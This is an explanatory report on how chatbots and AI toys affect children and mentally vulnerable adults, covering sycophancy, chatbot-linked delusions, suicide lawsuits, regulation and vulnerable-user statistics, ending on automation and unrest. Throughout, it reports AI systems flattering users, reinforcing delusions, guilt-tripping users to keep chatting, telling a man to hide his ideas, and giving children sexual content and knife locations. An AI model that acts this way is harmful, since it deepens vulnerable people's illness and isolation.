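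Other parents give their children a chatbot to talk to. The Guardian interviewed a father who, after listening to his four-year-old talk about Thomas the Tank Engine for 45 minutes, gave him a phone running ChatGPT's voice mode. Two hours later the boy was still talking to it. Parents also ask chatbots for advice, and they may not be able to tell when the advice is bad. When Calissa Leslie-Miller and colleagues at the University of Kansas showed 116 parents texts on child health, the parents could barely tell ChatGPT's texts from experts' and sometimes trusted ChatGPT's more.

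Figures for AI toys are scarcer. China had more than 1,500 registered AI toy companies by October 2025, but that count does not measure how many children play with the toys.

### Why chatbots might affect development

*Adolescent Health and Generative AI* (2026), an opinion article in JAMA Pediatrics, warns that AI often agrees with its users, and that relationships with it seldom involve the negotiation and sacrifice that friendships do. A school leaver told CBS News that in conversation with AI "you are always right". In an experiment by Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford, people who discussed a real quarrel with a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up than people whose chatbot was more critical.

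The participants in that experiment were adults. Teenagers might be more easily swayed because they are still learning how to handle conflict, or less easily swayed because parents, teachers and classmates contradict them every day.

Evidence on designs that prolong use also comes from adults. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. In 37 per cent of them, the app tried to keep the user from leaving, for instance by inducing guilt or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, such replies increased users' activity after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. Among American children who use AI, 20 per cent told Common Sense Media that a month without it would be hard, rising to 42 per cent among daily users. But only 11 per cent of teenage users enjoy AI "a lot", and 4 per cent of young people chose ChatGPT as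 the platform they couldn't live without, far fewer than chose YouTube. Most children evidently treat chatbots as a tool, but these answers are mostly about general assistants and may not hold for apps that present themselves as a boyfriend or girlfriend.

Another worry is that children will get less practice at things they find unpleasant. ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026) describes "relational displacement", in which a teenager talks to AI to avoid a hard conversation with a friend, relative or partner. Small children may similarly get less practice at inventing games. Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) argues that a good toy leaves 90 per cent of the play to the child, and that AI toys often take over the child's part.

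The closest test on children involved phones and tablets. Jenny Radesky and colleagues at the University of Michigan followed 422 children aged three to five. Children whose parents often used devices to calm them had stronger emotional reactions later, particularly boys. But parents also use phones most with difficult children, which may partly explain the result, and following families over time only partly solves that problem. It is also unclear whether a toy that answers would have the same effect as a video.

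The best experiment on whether AI replaces time with other people is again on adults. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. The longer break made people slightly less lonely, and they met more people in person. Most had used AI for work and practical tasks, so the likely explanation is that they asked other people for help instead. Teenagers who ask a chatbot rather than a classmate about an assignment might lose contact in the same way. So far, however, four in five teenagers who use AI companions spend more time with real friends than with the companions, according to ScienceAlert's *Almost 75% of American Teens Have Used AI Companions, Study Finds*, and 93 per cent of the young people in Gallup's study had at least one strong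 friendship in person.

### Are the children who confide in chatbots worse off?

Children who use AI daily are lonelier on average, but loneliness may be why they confide in chatbots. In the March 2026 survey by Common Sense Media, 54 per cent of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33 per cent of those who used it less than monthly or never. Daily users rated their happiness at 7.9 out of 10, while children who never used AI rated theirs at 8.5. Even if AI caused that whole gap in happiness, the average effect would be modest, although a few children could still be seriously harmed.

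The Jed Foundation, an American charity that works to prevent suicide among young people, surveyed 5,500 students aged 9 to 17. According to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), those who used AI when in distress reported worse mental health and more past suicidal thoughts and attempts. The foundation's head of research, Kayla Anderson, cautions that the data cannot show whether the AI use or the poor mental health came first. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, thinks each likely contributes to the other. In her view, preliminary data suggest that troubled children seek out AI, and that using it may then make their troubles worse.

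Studies that question the same people twice can help separate cause from effect, but the ones available did not focus on children. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because those users spent less time with people. Nearly two-thirds of the sample dropped out, which weakens this result because they may have fared differently. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults for a year and found that using social chatbots predicted more loneliness on one measure. On a broader measure, people who felt disconnected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict later disconnection.

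A review of this research, *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, concludes that some groups of users have been harmed, but that no one has yet measured the effect on whole populations. That seems right for children too. A large average effect on teenagers' wellbeing is unproven, and harm to a minority who are already struggling is more plausible.

In a survey of more than 1,300 Americans aged 13 to 24, 12 per cent had used AI for their mental health, and The Jed Foundation's *AI Can Be a Bridge to Care* reports that 65 per cent of those users turned to it because they had nobody they trusted to confide in. Many felt better for a while, but The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* reports that the relief often didn't last, and that experiences were worse when AI replaced other care than when it was one support among several.

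The clearest benefits come from products built for a narrow purpose. Lynn Koegel and colleagues at Stanford randomly assigned 30 autistic adolescents and adults either to practise empathetic replies with a chatbot called Noora or to wait. After four weeks, those who had practised also gave better replies in conversation with people. In an earlier study by Brian Scassellati and colleagues at Yale, 12 autistic children spent half an hour a day for a month with a social robot at home and became better at sharing attention with adults, though the study had no control group. Ying Xu and colleagues found that children aged three to six understood a story about as well when a voice assistant asked them questions about it as when an adult did, though they spoke less fully to the machine. None of these products was an open-ended companion, and the robot and the reading assistant followed their designers'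 scripts.

### How companions and toys handle risky messages

In 2025 the psychiatrist Andrew Clark posed as a troubled teenager to ten therapy and companion chatbots. He proposed six bad ideas to each, such as dropping out of school or a 14-year-old dating a 24-year-old teacher. The chatbots endorsed the idea in 19 of the 60 cases, and none of the ten opposed all six. Newer models may do better, but in March 2026, 17 per cent of children who had used chatbots told Common Sense Media that one had said or shown something unsuitable for their age, and more than half of those had not told a trusted adult. Of the children who had discussed their feelings with AI, 39 per cent had received information from a chatbot on where to get mental health support.

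Toys have many of the same faults. In 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, found that a talking teddy bear called Kumma discussed sexual topics and explained where to find knives. OpenAI, whose model the bear used, cut off the manufacturer's access. A year later PIRG tested seven more chatbot toys. Two of them, a panda and a bunny, gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous objects, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Their filters became less reliable as conversations went on. PIRG's testers were adults looking for faults, so the results don't measure how often children hear such answers.

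University of Cambridge researchers watched small children play with a plush robot called Gabbo and saw it respond poorly when they expressed feelings. Aniefuna's *AI Toys Are Entering Early Childhood* describes a three-year-old who told the toy he was sad. Gabbo told him not to worry and offered to keep the fun going. When a five-year-old kissed it and said she loved it, it reminded her to follow its guidelines. The study was small and did not measure lasting effects. Radesky, who contributed to Common Sense Media's tests of the most popular AI toys, is more worried that the toys are too warm, and told Marketplace that their flattering features harm development (*Some AI toys may be unsafe for kids, report finds*, 2026).

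### The deaths that led to lawsuits

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google, which had licensed its technology. She alleged that the app had drawn him into a sexualised relationship and failed to respond properly when he spoke of suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the US constitution. The family of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado, alleged that the app had contributed to her death. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle both cases and several brought by other families, so no jury would decide whether the app had caused the deaths.

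The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him, discouraged him from confiding in his family, and brought up suicide far more often than he did, and that OpenAI's own software had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It replied in November 2025 that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had bypassed its safeguards in violation of its terms, and that he had been suicidal for years before he used it. Both accounts could be partly true, because a chatbot can repeatedly urge someone to seek help and still do harm in other messages. Several more families have since sued OpenAI.

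OpenAI conceded in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. PIRG found the same fault in AI toys. The fault matters most for children who have the longest conversations.

These cases can't show how often chatbots contribute to a death. The suicide rate among Americans aged 10 to 24 rose from 6.8 per 100,000 in 2007 to 11.0 in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so chatbots did not start the rise. If chatbots contributed to a few dozen additional deaths a year, the increase would be almost invisible in national statistics.

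The companies changed their products under this pressure. Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended chats in November 2025. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, including alerts when its system detects signs of acute distress, and later began to estimate users' ages from how they use ChatGPT. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's withdrew two of the toys PIRG had tested, according to Toy News Online's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026).

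### Rules for minors, and whether age limits work

California has gone further than any other American state in regulating chatbots. Since January 2026 it has required companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. Every three hours, they must also remind users they know are minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Families can sue companies that break the law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept minors from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably harm them, because he feared it would amount to a ban. Toy News Online reports that California also plans to pause sales of AI chatbot toys for under-16s from 1 January 2027.

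In October 2025, US senators from both parties introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbot companies to verify users' ages. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they test companions and limit harm to children. The inquiry gathers information and doesn't accuse the companies of breaking the law.

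The EU's AI Act forbids systems that exploit a person's age to distort their behaviour in seriously harmful ways, but it sets no minimum age for using AI companions. The European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 in a non-binding vote in November 2025. From 2030, new EU toy rules will require manufacturers to consider risks to children's mental health. China's internet regulator proposed more intrusive controls in December 2025. Its draft would require a guardian's consent before a minor uses AI for emotional companionship, and would require a human to take over when any user talks about suicide.

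Most of these rules depend on knowing who is a child. The existing limit of 13 usually relies on the date of birth a user types in. More than a third of nine-year-olds already use chatbots, and the Youth AI Safety Institute concludes that age gating "doesn't appear to be working". Face scans are harder to fool, but in a 2024 test by the American standards agency, even good software misjudged ages by about three years on average. It would treat some 15-year-olds as adults and ask some 20-year-olds for identification. In the largest experiment with enforcement, Australia barred under-16s from social media in December 2025, and platforms closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts within weeks. Many children had more than one account, and the figure doesn't measure how many opened new ones or moved to chatbots, most of which the ban doesn't cover.

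### How soon could the effects appear?

Children have taken up chatbots about as quickly as an earlier generation took up social media. By 2009, three years after Facebook opened to the public, 73 per cent of American teenagers who were online used social media. Researchers still disagree about how much it has harmed that generation. The effects of chatbots could take as long to assess, particularly because the products change every few months, so a study of one model may describe something children no longer use.

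A child born when ChatGPT came out turned four in November 2026 and will reach 18 in 2040. Even today's 9- to 17-year-olds will be only 13 to 21 at the end of 2030. If AI companions leave them worse at handling conflict or keeping friends, employers and voters will hardly notice by then. But suicides, exposure to sexual content and dependence can occur within months of a product's release, and parents' anger can spread much faster than the harm. Before 2030, the more likely strains on a country are therefore more families seeking help from child mental health services, which often already have waiting lists, and distrust of the companies and of the governments that let them sell to children.

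## How often do chatbots harm adults who are mentally vulnerable?

Chatbots could harm vulnerable adults mainly by encouraging a false belief until it becomes a delusion, deepening a wish to die, or fostering a dependence that crowds out other people. Evidence on delusions comes mostly from case reports and hospital records, evidence on suicide largely from lawsuits, and evidence on dependence from surveys and trials. Known cases of serious harm are few compared with the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots, but doctors have only recently begun to look for such cases.

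### How a delusion develops

In August 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned that chatbots might trigger delusions in people prone to psychosis, a loss of contact with reality. He had tried ChatGPT and had what he called a gut feeling that it was risky for such people, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. Users and relatives later sent him stories that seemed to support his warning. In *Chatbots and delusions*, he extended the idea to mania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy.

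Published cases tend to follow a similar course. People start with practical questions, move on to personal or spiritual ones, and spend more and more time with the chatbot, often at night. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who develop delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. They may sleep badly and withdraw from other people before anyone notices a strange belief. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* notes that hallucinations, which are common in schizophrenia, are often absent.

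*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), one of the first detailed clinical accounts, describes a 26-year-old medical professional whose brother had died three years earlier. After 36 hours without sleep, she asked ChatGPT whether he had left behind an AI version of himself. The chatbot warned that it could not replace him, but also listed traces of him online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she grew more convinced, it told her she wasn't crazy, and hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital. Her delusions cleared up with medication but returned three months later, after she had stopped taking it, resumed using ChatGPT and again lost sleep.

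Danish psychiatrists have described a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. While finishing his master's thesis, he uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. Within weeks he believed he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT encouraged him and urged him to keep his ideas from people who wouldn't understand. He contacted politicians and spent two days wandering the grounds of parliament before his family took him to hospital. Seven months after his discharge, he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

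In both cases the user's belief and the chatbot's agreement seem to have strengthened each other. Thompson explains in *The Looming Social Crisis of AI Friends and Chatbot Therapists* that developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and that people sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a correct one. Models therefore learn "sycophancy", a tendency to agree with users and praise them. A model also bases each reply on the conversation so far. If a user writes that a newsreader is sending them signals and the model replies as if interested, its next reply builds on both messages. The user then elaborates on the idea, and the model builds on that too. *The Parallel Consultation* reports that some researchers call this an "amplification spiral". A sceptical friend would normally interrupt it, but a chatbot is always available to continue the conversation.

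A chatbot that constantly agrees can mislead its user. Suppose someone thinks a strange idea has a 1 per cent chance of being true and asks seven candid friends, each twice as likely to agree with a true idea as with a false one. If all seven agree independently, the chance rises to 56 per cent. A sycophantic chatbot might agree with 95 per cent of true ideas and 90 per cent of false ones. Seven agreements from it should raise the chance to only about 1.5 per cent, or less if they all come from the same conversation. A user who trusts the chatbot as they would trust candid friends will become far too confident. Delusions involve more than bad reasoning, so this can explain them only in part.

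### Is the chatbot the cause?

The woman in the American case had other risk factors. She had a history of depression, took a prescribed stimulant and had hardly slept. Her second episode also developed largely without encouragement from ChatGPT. Pierre and colleagues add that delusions have long featured new technology, so some patients might have had the same illness but with delusions about something else. But they also read her chat logs and concluded that the chatbot had helped to form her delusions, whereas a television or radio only features in them. The Danish man's illness is harder to explain without ChatGPT, although he was under severe stress and many people have their first manic episode in their twenties.

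People at risk of psychosis also use chatbots more, so some would fall ill during heavy use even if chatbots were harmless. Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, surveyed about 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 25. Among AI users, 22 per cent of those with high scores on a screening test for psychosis risk used it several times a day, compared with 10 per cent of the rest. Those with high scores also had about three times the odds of regarding a chatbot as a therapist. Between 13 and 31 per cent of them agreed with each statement describing a delusion-like experience with AI. The test classed 28 per cent of the sample as at elevated risk, but most of those people will never develop psychosis.

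Heavy chatbot use can also be a sign that an illness is getting worse. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who already had delusions when he began treatment, and who started spending most evenings with a chatbot while the treatment was failing.

Chat logs give more detail about the chatbot's role. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes an analysis in which chatbots frequently reinforced delusional and even dangerous beliefs. The more than 390,000 messages came from only 19 people, all of whom had reported being harmed, so the analysis can show how a delusional spiral develops but can't be used to estimate how many users experience one.

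### What hospital records show

Østergaard's group searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in central Denmark for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". In notes written up to June 2025, the researchers found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have made their condition worse, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. Eleven of the 38 had delusions, and six had suicidal thoughts or had harmed themselves. Another 32 patients seemed to have used chatbots constructively, for instance to understand their symptoms or ease loneliness.

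A larger American study appeared in October 2026. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center looked at 215,712 people who had received mental health care there since December 2022. They classed 28 of them, or 1.3 in 10,000, as having psychosis linked to chatbot use. This is close to the Danish figure of two in 10,000 for delusions.

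In 64 per cent of the Vanderbilt cases the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms, and in another 21 per cent it was the subject of the delusion. That leaves about four patients in whom it might have triggered new symptoms. A further 28 patients had delusions about AI but no record of using it, which supports the point that people can have delusions about a new technology without using it. Of the patients whose psychosis was linked to chatbot use, 61 per cent were in their first episode. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, thinks people at that stage are especially vulnerable because they are looking for an explanation of what is happening to them.

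Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for its sycophancy. The timing is only limited evidence against GPT-4o, because the number of ChatGPT users also grew enormously after that date and doctors became more likely to ask patients about chatbot use.

Both studies probably missed many cases. The Danish man mentioned ChatGPT in the emergency department, but nobody asked him more about it. His psychiatrist did not learn how large a part it had played until months later, after he had read a newspaper article about similar cases and contacted the journalist. Østergaard believes his study found only "the tip of the iceberg", though he also thinks growing awareness among staff explains part of the rise in recorded cases. If the Vanderbilt researchers missed nine cases out of ten, the true share would still be about 0.13 per cent of patients.

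So far nobody has shown that chatbots have increased psychiatric admissions. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, counted a dozen patients in 2025 who needed hospital treatment for psychosis in which AI had played a significant role, according to WIRED's *AI Psychosis Is Rarely Psychosis at All*. John Torous, who treats psychosis at a Harvard teaching hospital, expected a wave of such patients after reading the news stories, but it never came (Boles, 2026, *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?*).

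National statistics would show only a large increase in mental illness linked to chatbots. The American public health agency's *Mental Health-Related Emergency Department Visits* tracks visits for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder every month, but doesn't record whether the patient had been using a chatbot. Diagnoses of psychosis were also rising for other reasons. According to HealthDay's *Incidence of psychotic disorders higher in more recent birth cohorts*, Canadians born between 2000 and 2004 were about twice as likely to have been diagnosed with a psychotic disorder by age 20 as those born in the late 1970s. The younger group turned 20 between 2020 and 2024, so many of them were diagnosed before chatbots were widely used.

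### What OpenAI's figures can and cannot show

The largest numbers in this debate come from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 how many users show signs of serious distress in a given week (OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025)). ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025).

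| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Users, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The three groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. Multiplying the weekly figures by 52 would not give an annual total either, because many of the same people appear week after week.

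Some of those counted are not in distress. OpenAI says its system must accept some false alarms to catch enough of the real cases. Suppose that 0.05 per cent of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the system detects 80 per cent of them but also wrongly flags 0.03 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 0.07 per cent of users, as OpenAI's did, and more than two-fifths of those flagged would be false alarms. These error rates are invented, but they show how much small errors can change the figure. The system could also miss people. Thompson describes an autistic man who went to hospital twice with mania after ChatGPT had endorsed his theory of faster-than-light travel, and software could easily misclassify such conversations as enthusiasm about physics.

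ChatGPT has 800 million users, so many of them would be in distress even if it had no effect on anyone's mind. About one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia and about one in 200 has bipolar disorder. At those rates, more than six million users would have one of these conditions, over ten times the number who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a week. Roughly 25 to 50 people in 100,000 develop a first psychosis each year, which is 4,000 to 8,000 a week among 800 million people. Some of them will be using ChatGPT heavily when they fall ill.

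The suicide figure is also close to what one would expect. In 2023 about 1.4 per cent of American adults made a plan to kill themselves. If planning typically lasts four weeks, about 0.11 per cent of adults are planning suicide in any given week (1.4 × 4/52), compared with the 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT users who showed signs of planning or intent. The comparison is rough, because ChatGPT's users live all over the world and not everyone with a plan would tell a chatbot.

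These figures therefore count people who may be in distress, not people whom ChatGPT has harmed. Measuring the harm would require knowing how they would have fared without it. If ChatGPT harmed one in 100 of the 560,000 people, that would be 5,600 people in that week. If it also led two in 100 to seek treatment sooner, it might do more good than harm. OpenAI's percentages would be the same in both cases.

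More recently, Anthropic researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might be distorting users' view of reality or weakening their control over their own decisions. They found a severe potential for distorting reality in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, according to Futurism's *Psychosis Epidemic*. This rate measures potential rather than actual harm, and it can't be compared with OpenAI's because it counts conversations rather than users. The researchers also found that users tended to rate the more worrying conversations more highly, which suggests that companies that train models to please users will keep recreating the problem.

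### Can chatbots treat people?

Some chatbots relieve symptoms. In a trial published in 2025, Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot they had built, on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half had access to it for four weeks while the rest waited. Among its users, symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51 per cent, symptoms of anxiety by 31 per cent and concerns about weight and body image by 19 per cent. These improvements were considerably larger than those in the waiting group.

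Trials that compare a treatment with a waiting list tend to exaggerate its benefit, because people on the list get no attention and know they are missing out. Experts also wrote Therabot's training conversations, and staff monitored what it told users. The trial therefore shows what a supervised product can do for depression and anxiety, but it provides little evidence about general chatbots or people with psychosis. Østergaard says he is "not impressed" by the trials so far.

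In 2025, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text or one of two voices, and to personal, practical or free conversation. People averaged about five minutes a day. Those who used it longest were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable by the end. But they had chosen how long to use it, so the loneliness may have come first. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it could not show whether ChatGPT makes people lonelier. The experiment described earlier, in which people gave up AI assistants, is better evidence that it can, though the effect was small.

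The benefits of ordinary advice from a chatbot may not last. In a trial of 2,302 people by the UK's AI Security Institute, some participants discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Three-quarters of them later said they had followed its advice. After two to three weeks, they were no better or worse off, on average, than people who had chatted with it about their hobbies. A few people could be badly harmed without noticeably changing an average like this.

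Reassurance from a chatbot can itself be a problem. Thompson quotes a writer with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) whose family had stopped answering her anxious questions because reassurance reinforces the condition. ChatGPT kept answering them, whereas a human therapist would have recognised the pattern and refused.

The evidence on suicide is the weakest. The parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old Texan who killed himself in July 2025, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him during an hours-long conversation. Bethanie Maples and colleagues at Stanford surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, and 30 said, without being asked, that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. Neither a lawsuit nor a survey of an app's own users can show whether chatbots prevent more deaths than they cause.

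For many people the alternative to a chatbot is no help at all. According to the World Health Organization, fewer than a third of people with psychosis worldwide receive any mental health care. One theme in JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results*, a survey of mental health professionals and others, is that unmet need is "itself a safety argument", because a rule that stops chatbots from discussing distress would leave some people with nobody to talk to.

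British therapists reported a 49 per cent rise over twelve months in the number of patients who turn to AI for support (Newton, 2026, *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%*). Seven in ten of the 197 practitioners surveyed were concerned about this use. The survey leaves out the people at greatest risk, who have no therapist to notice when a chatbot is making them worse.

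### What developers changed

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then withdrew the update within days because it had made the model too flattering. The company said it had given too much weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some users protested when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less agreeable GPT-5 that August. One said they had lost their "only friend", according to the newsletter Transformer, and OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying customers.

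By October 2025 OpenAI had made it easier to reach crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks, and begun sending sensitive conversations to safer models. With help from more than 170 clinicians, it trained GPT-5 to avoid endorsing delusions and to encourage contact with other people. In OpenAI's own tests on difficult conversations, the share of acceptable answers rose from 27 to 92 per cent for psychosis, mania and similar problems, from 77 to 91 per cent for suicide, and from 50 to 97 per cent for emotional reliance.

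OpenAI wrote both the test and the definition of a good answer, so an outside comparison would be more convincing. The clinicians it recruited found a smaller improvement, with the new GPT-5 giving 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o. They agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

Independent tests lag behind the products. In March 2026, Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* covered research on versions up to GPT-5, which was already seven months old and has since had several successors. Chatbots seem to have the most trouble with subtle delusions. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a test with simulated users in which models were more likely to reinforce a delusion when the user only hinted at it. Researchers at McGill University, posing as a deluded user, told Google's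 Gemini that they were going to the top of a tall building to share their message with the world. Gemini wished them "profound clarity". The patient described by Pierre and colleagues found GPT-5 "much harder to manipulate" than GPT-4o, but she became ill again.

Withdrawing a model that flatters people may protect future users while hurting those who already depend on it. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, about one user in 1,000 still chose it on a given day. That could be hundreds of thousands of people, and some of them campaigned to keep it. Similarly, when Replika stopped its chatbots from engaging in erotic conversation in 2023, moderators of a user forum posted suicide prevention advice.

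Because so many people use the same few models, a single update can make a product safer or less safe for hundreds of millions of users within days. This sets chatbots apart from older risks to mental health such as drugs or alcohol, and means a company's mistake could affect vulnerable people in many countries at once.

### How large would the effect have to be?

In Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander used a survey of his readers to estimate that AI psychosis occurs in about one person in 100,000 a year on a strict definition and one in 10,000 on a loose one. A modest rise in psychosis could strain specialist services, which are small. A national audit of teams that treat early psychosis in England and Wales covered just over 15,600 patients and found that care varied widely from place to place, according to TRFT Library and Knowledge Service's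 *Early intervention in psychosis* (2026).

At the strict rate, there would be about 490 cases a year among the 49 million adults in England and Wales. If each case added a patient who stayed with an early psychosis team for three years, the teams would eventually have about 1,470 more patients, a rise of 9 per cent that some teams would struggle to handle. At the loose rate, their caseload would nearly double, but many people who meet the loose definition would never need such care. Both figures are probably too high, because Alexander's readers are not typical of the population and, in the Vanderbilt records, chatbots mostly worsened symptoms that patients already had. The evidence is therefore consistent with some extra pressure on psychosis services, but not with a surge that would overwhelm hospitals.

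Suicide statistics also rule out a very large effect. About 49,000 Americans killed themselves in each of 2022, 2023 and 2024, while ChatGPT grew from no users to hundreds of millions. As with young people, a smaller effect could still go unnoticed in the totals, and an increase of 1 per cent would mean nearly 500 more deaths a year.

Public order is less at risk. A few people with chatbot-associated delusions have become violent, including a 35-year-old American with a history of severe mental illness who believed that OpenAI had killed an AI entity he called Juliet. Police shot him dead after he attacked them with a knife. But riots need many people with a shared grievance, and a delusion developed alone with a chatbot usually isolates the person who has it. The more realistic danger is that one deluded person attacks a public figure, which could provoke unrest in a country that was already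 tense. Dependence on chatbots affects more people than delusions do, but people who withdraw into conversations with a chatbot are less likely to join a crowd, so the political effects of dependence would more probably be loneliness and distrust than violence.

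## Does losing work to machines lead to unrest?

Past job losses have often changed how people vote. They have led to riots less often, mainly where people had no other work to turn to. Since 1945, they have not by themselves brought down a rich democracy. None of these episodes involved AI, so they are a good guide only if job losses from AI would resemble them.

### Votes and polarisation

Imports from China are a useful comparison because they took factory jobs from some American towns very quickly but not from others. Between 2000 and 2010, China's share of the world's manufacturing exports rose from 4.8 to 15.1 per cent. In *Importing Political Polarization?*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) estimated how badly this hit each local labour market, based on the industries people there had worked in beforehand. Imports can also rise because American demand changes, which might affect voters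 in other ways. They therefore used only the growth that came from China's increasing ability to export, which they inferred from its sales to other rich countries.

The table compares places more exposed to the imports than three-quarters of the country with places more exposed than only a quarter of it.

| Outcome | Difference in the more exposed places | Strength of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout in House elections, 2002–2010 | +2.6 points | Clear |
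| Donations from left-wing donors, 2002–2010 | About +35% | Clear |
| Donations from right-wing donors, 2002–2010 | About +23% | Borderline |
| Chance of electing a Republican to the House, 2002–2010 | +11.8 points | Just significant |
| Republican share of the House vote, 2002–2010 | No clear change | – |
| Republican share of the presidential vote, 2000–2016 | +1 point | Borderline |

Republicans could win more seats without more votes overall because they seem to have gained ground in competitive districts while losing it in safe ones. Moderate Democrats lost the most. They tended to be replaced by conservative Republicans where most residents were white and non-Hispanic, and by more left-wing Democrats elsewhere. Autor and colleagues call their evidence "strong though not definitive", which seems fair because several of the results are borderline.

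A shift of one percentage point can decide a close presidential election. Autor and colleagues calculate that if imports had grown half as much, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin in 2016, and therefore the presidency. This assumes that imports affected the vote only through local economies. Most of the new imports had arrived by 2008, but their political effect, Republican gains in the House, began only in 2010 and lasted through 2016. If job losses from AI followed similar timing, those in 2028 could still affect elections in the mid-2030s.

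Industrial robots had a similar effect in Europe. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) studied 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015 in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*. They estimated which jobs each person would probably have held before robots spread, given their skills, background and region. They then accounted for how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast the country was installing robots. This method can capture the exposure of someone who lost a factory job to a robot and now drives a taxi, which a survey asking only about current work would miss.

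People more exposed to automation than three-quarters of the population were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people more exposed than only a quarter, according to Bocconi University, where the three researchers work. Average support for these parties was about 5 per cent, so the difference is large. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for hostility to immigration and fear of losing status. PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds* reports that they still regard automation as one cause among many.

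### The threshing machine riots

In the early nineteenth century, English farm labourers earned up to half of their winter income from threshing, which means beating grain out of its husks. Horse-driven threshing machines, which spread quickly after 1810, made each worker about five times as productive. From August 1830, labourers burned farm buildings, attacked local authorities and smashed machines, often in the name of a fictitious "Captain Swing". More than 3,000 incidents took place across 45 counties before the army restored order, and the courts passed 252 death sentences.

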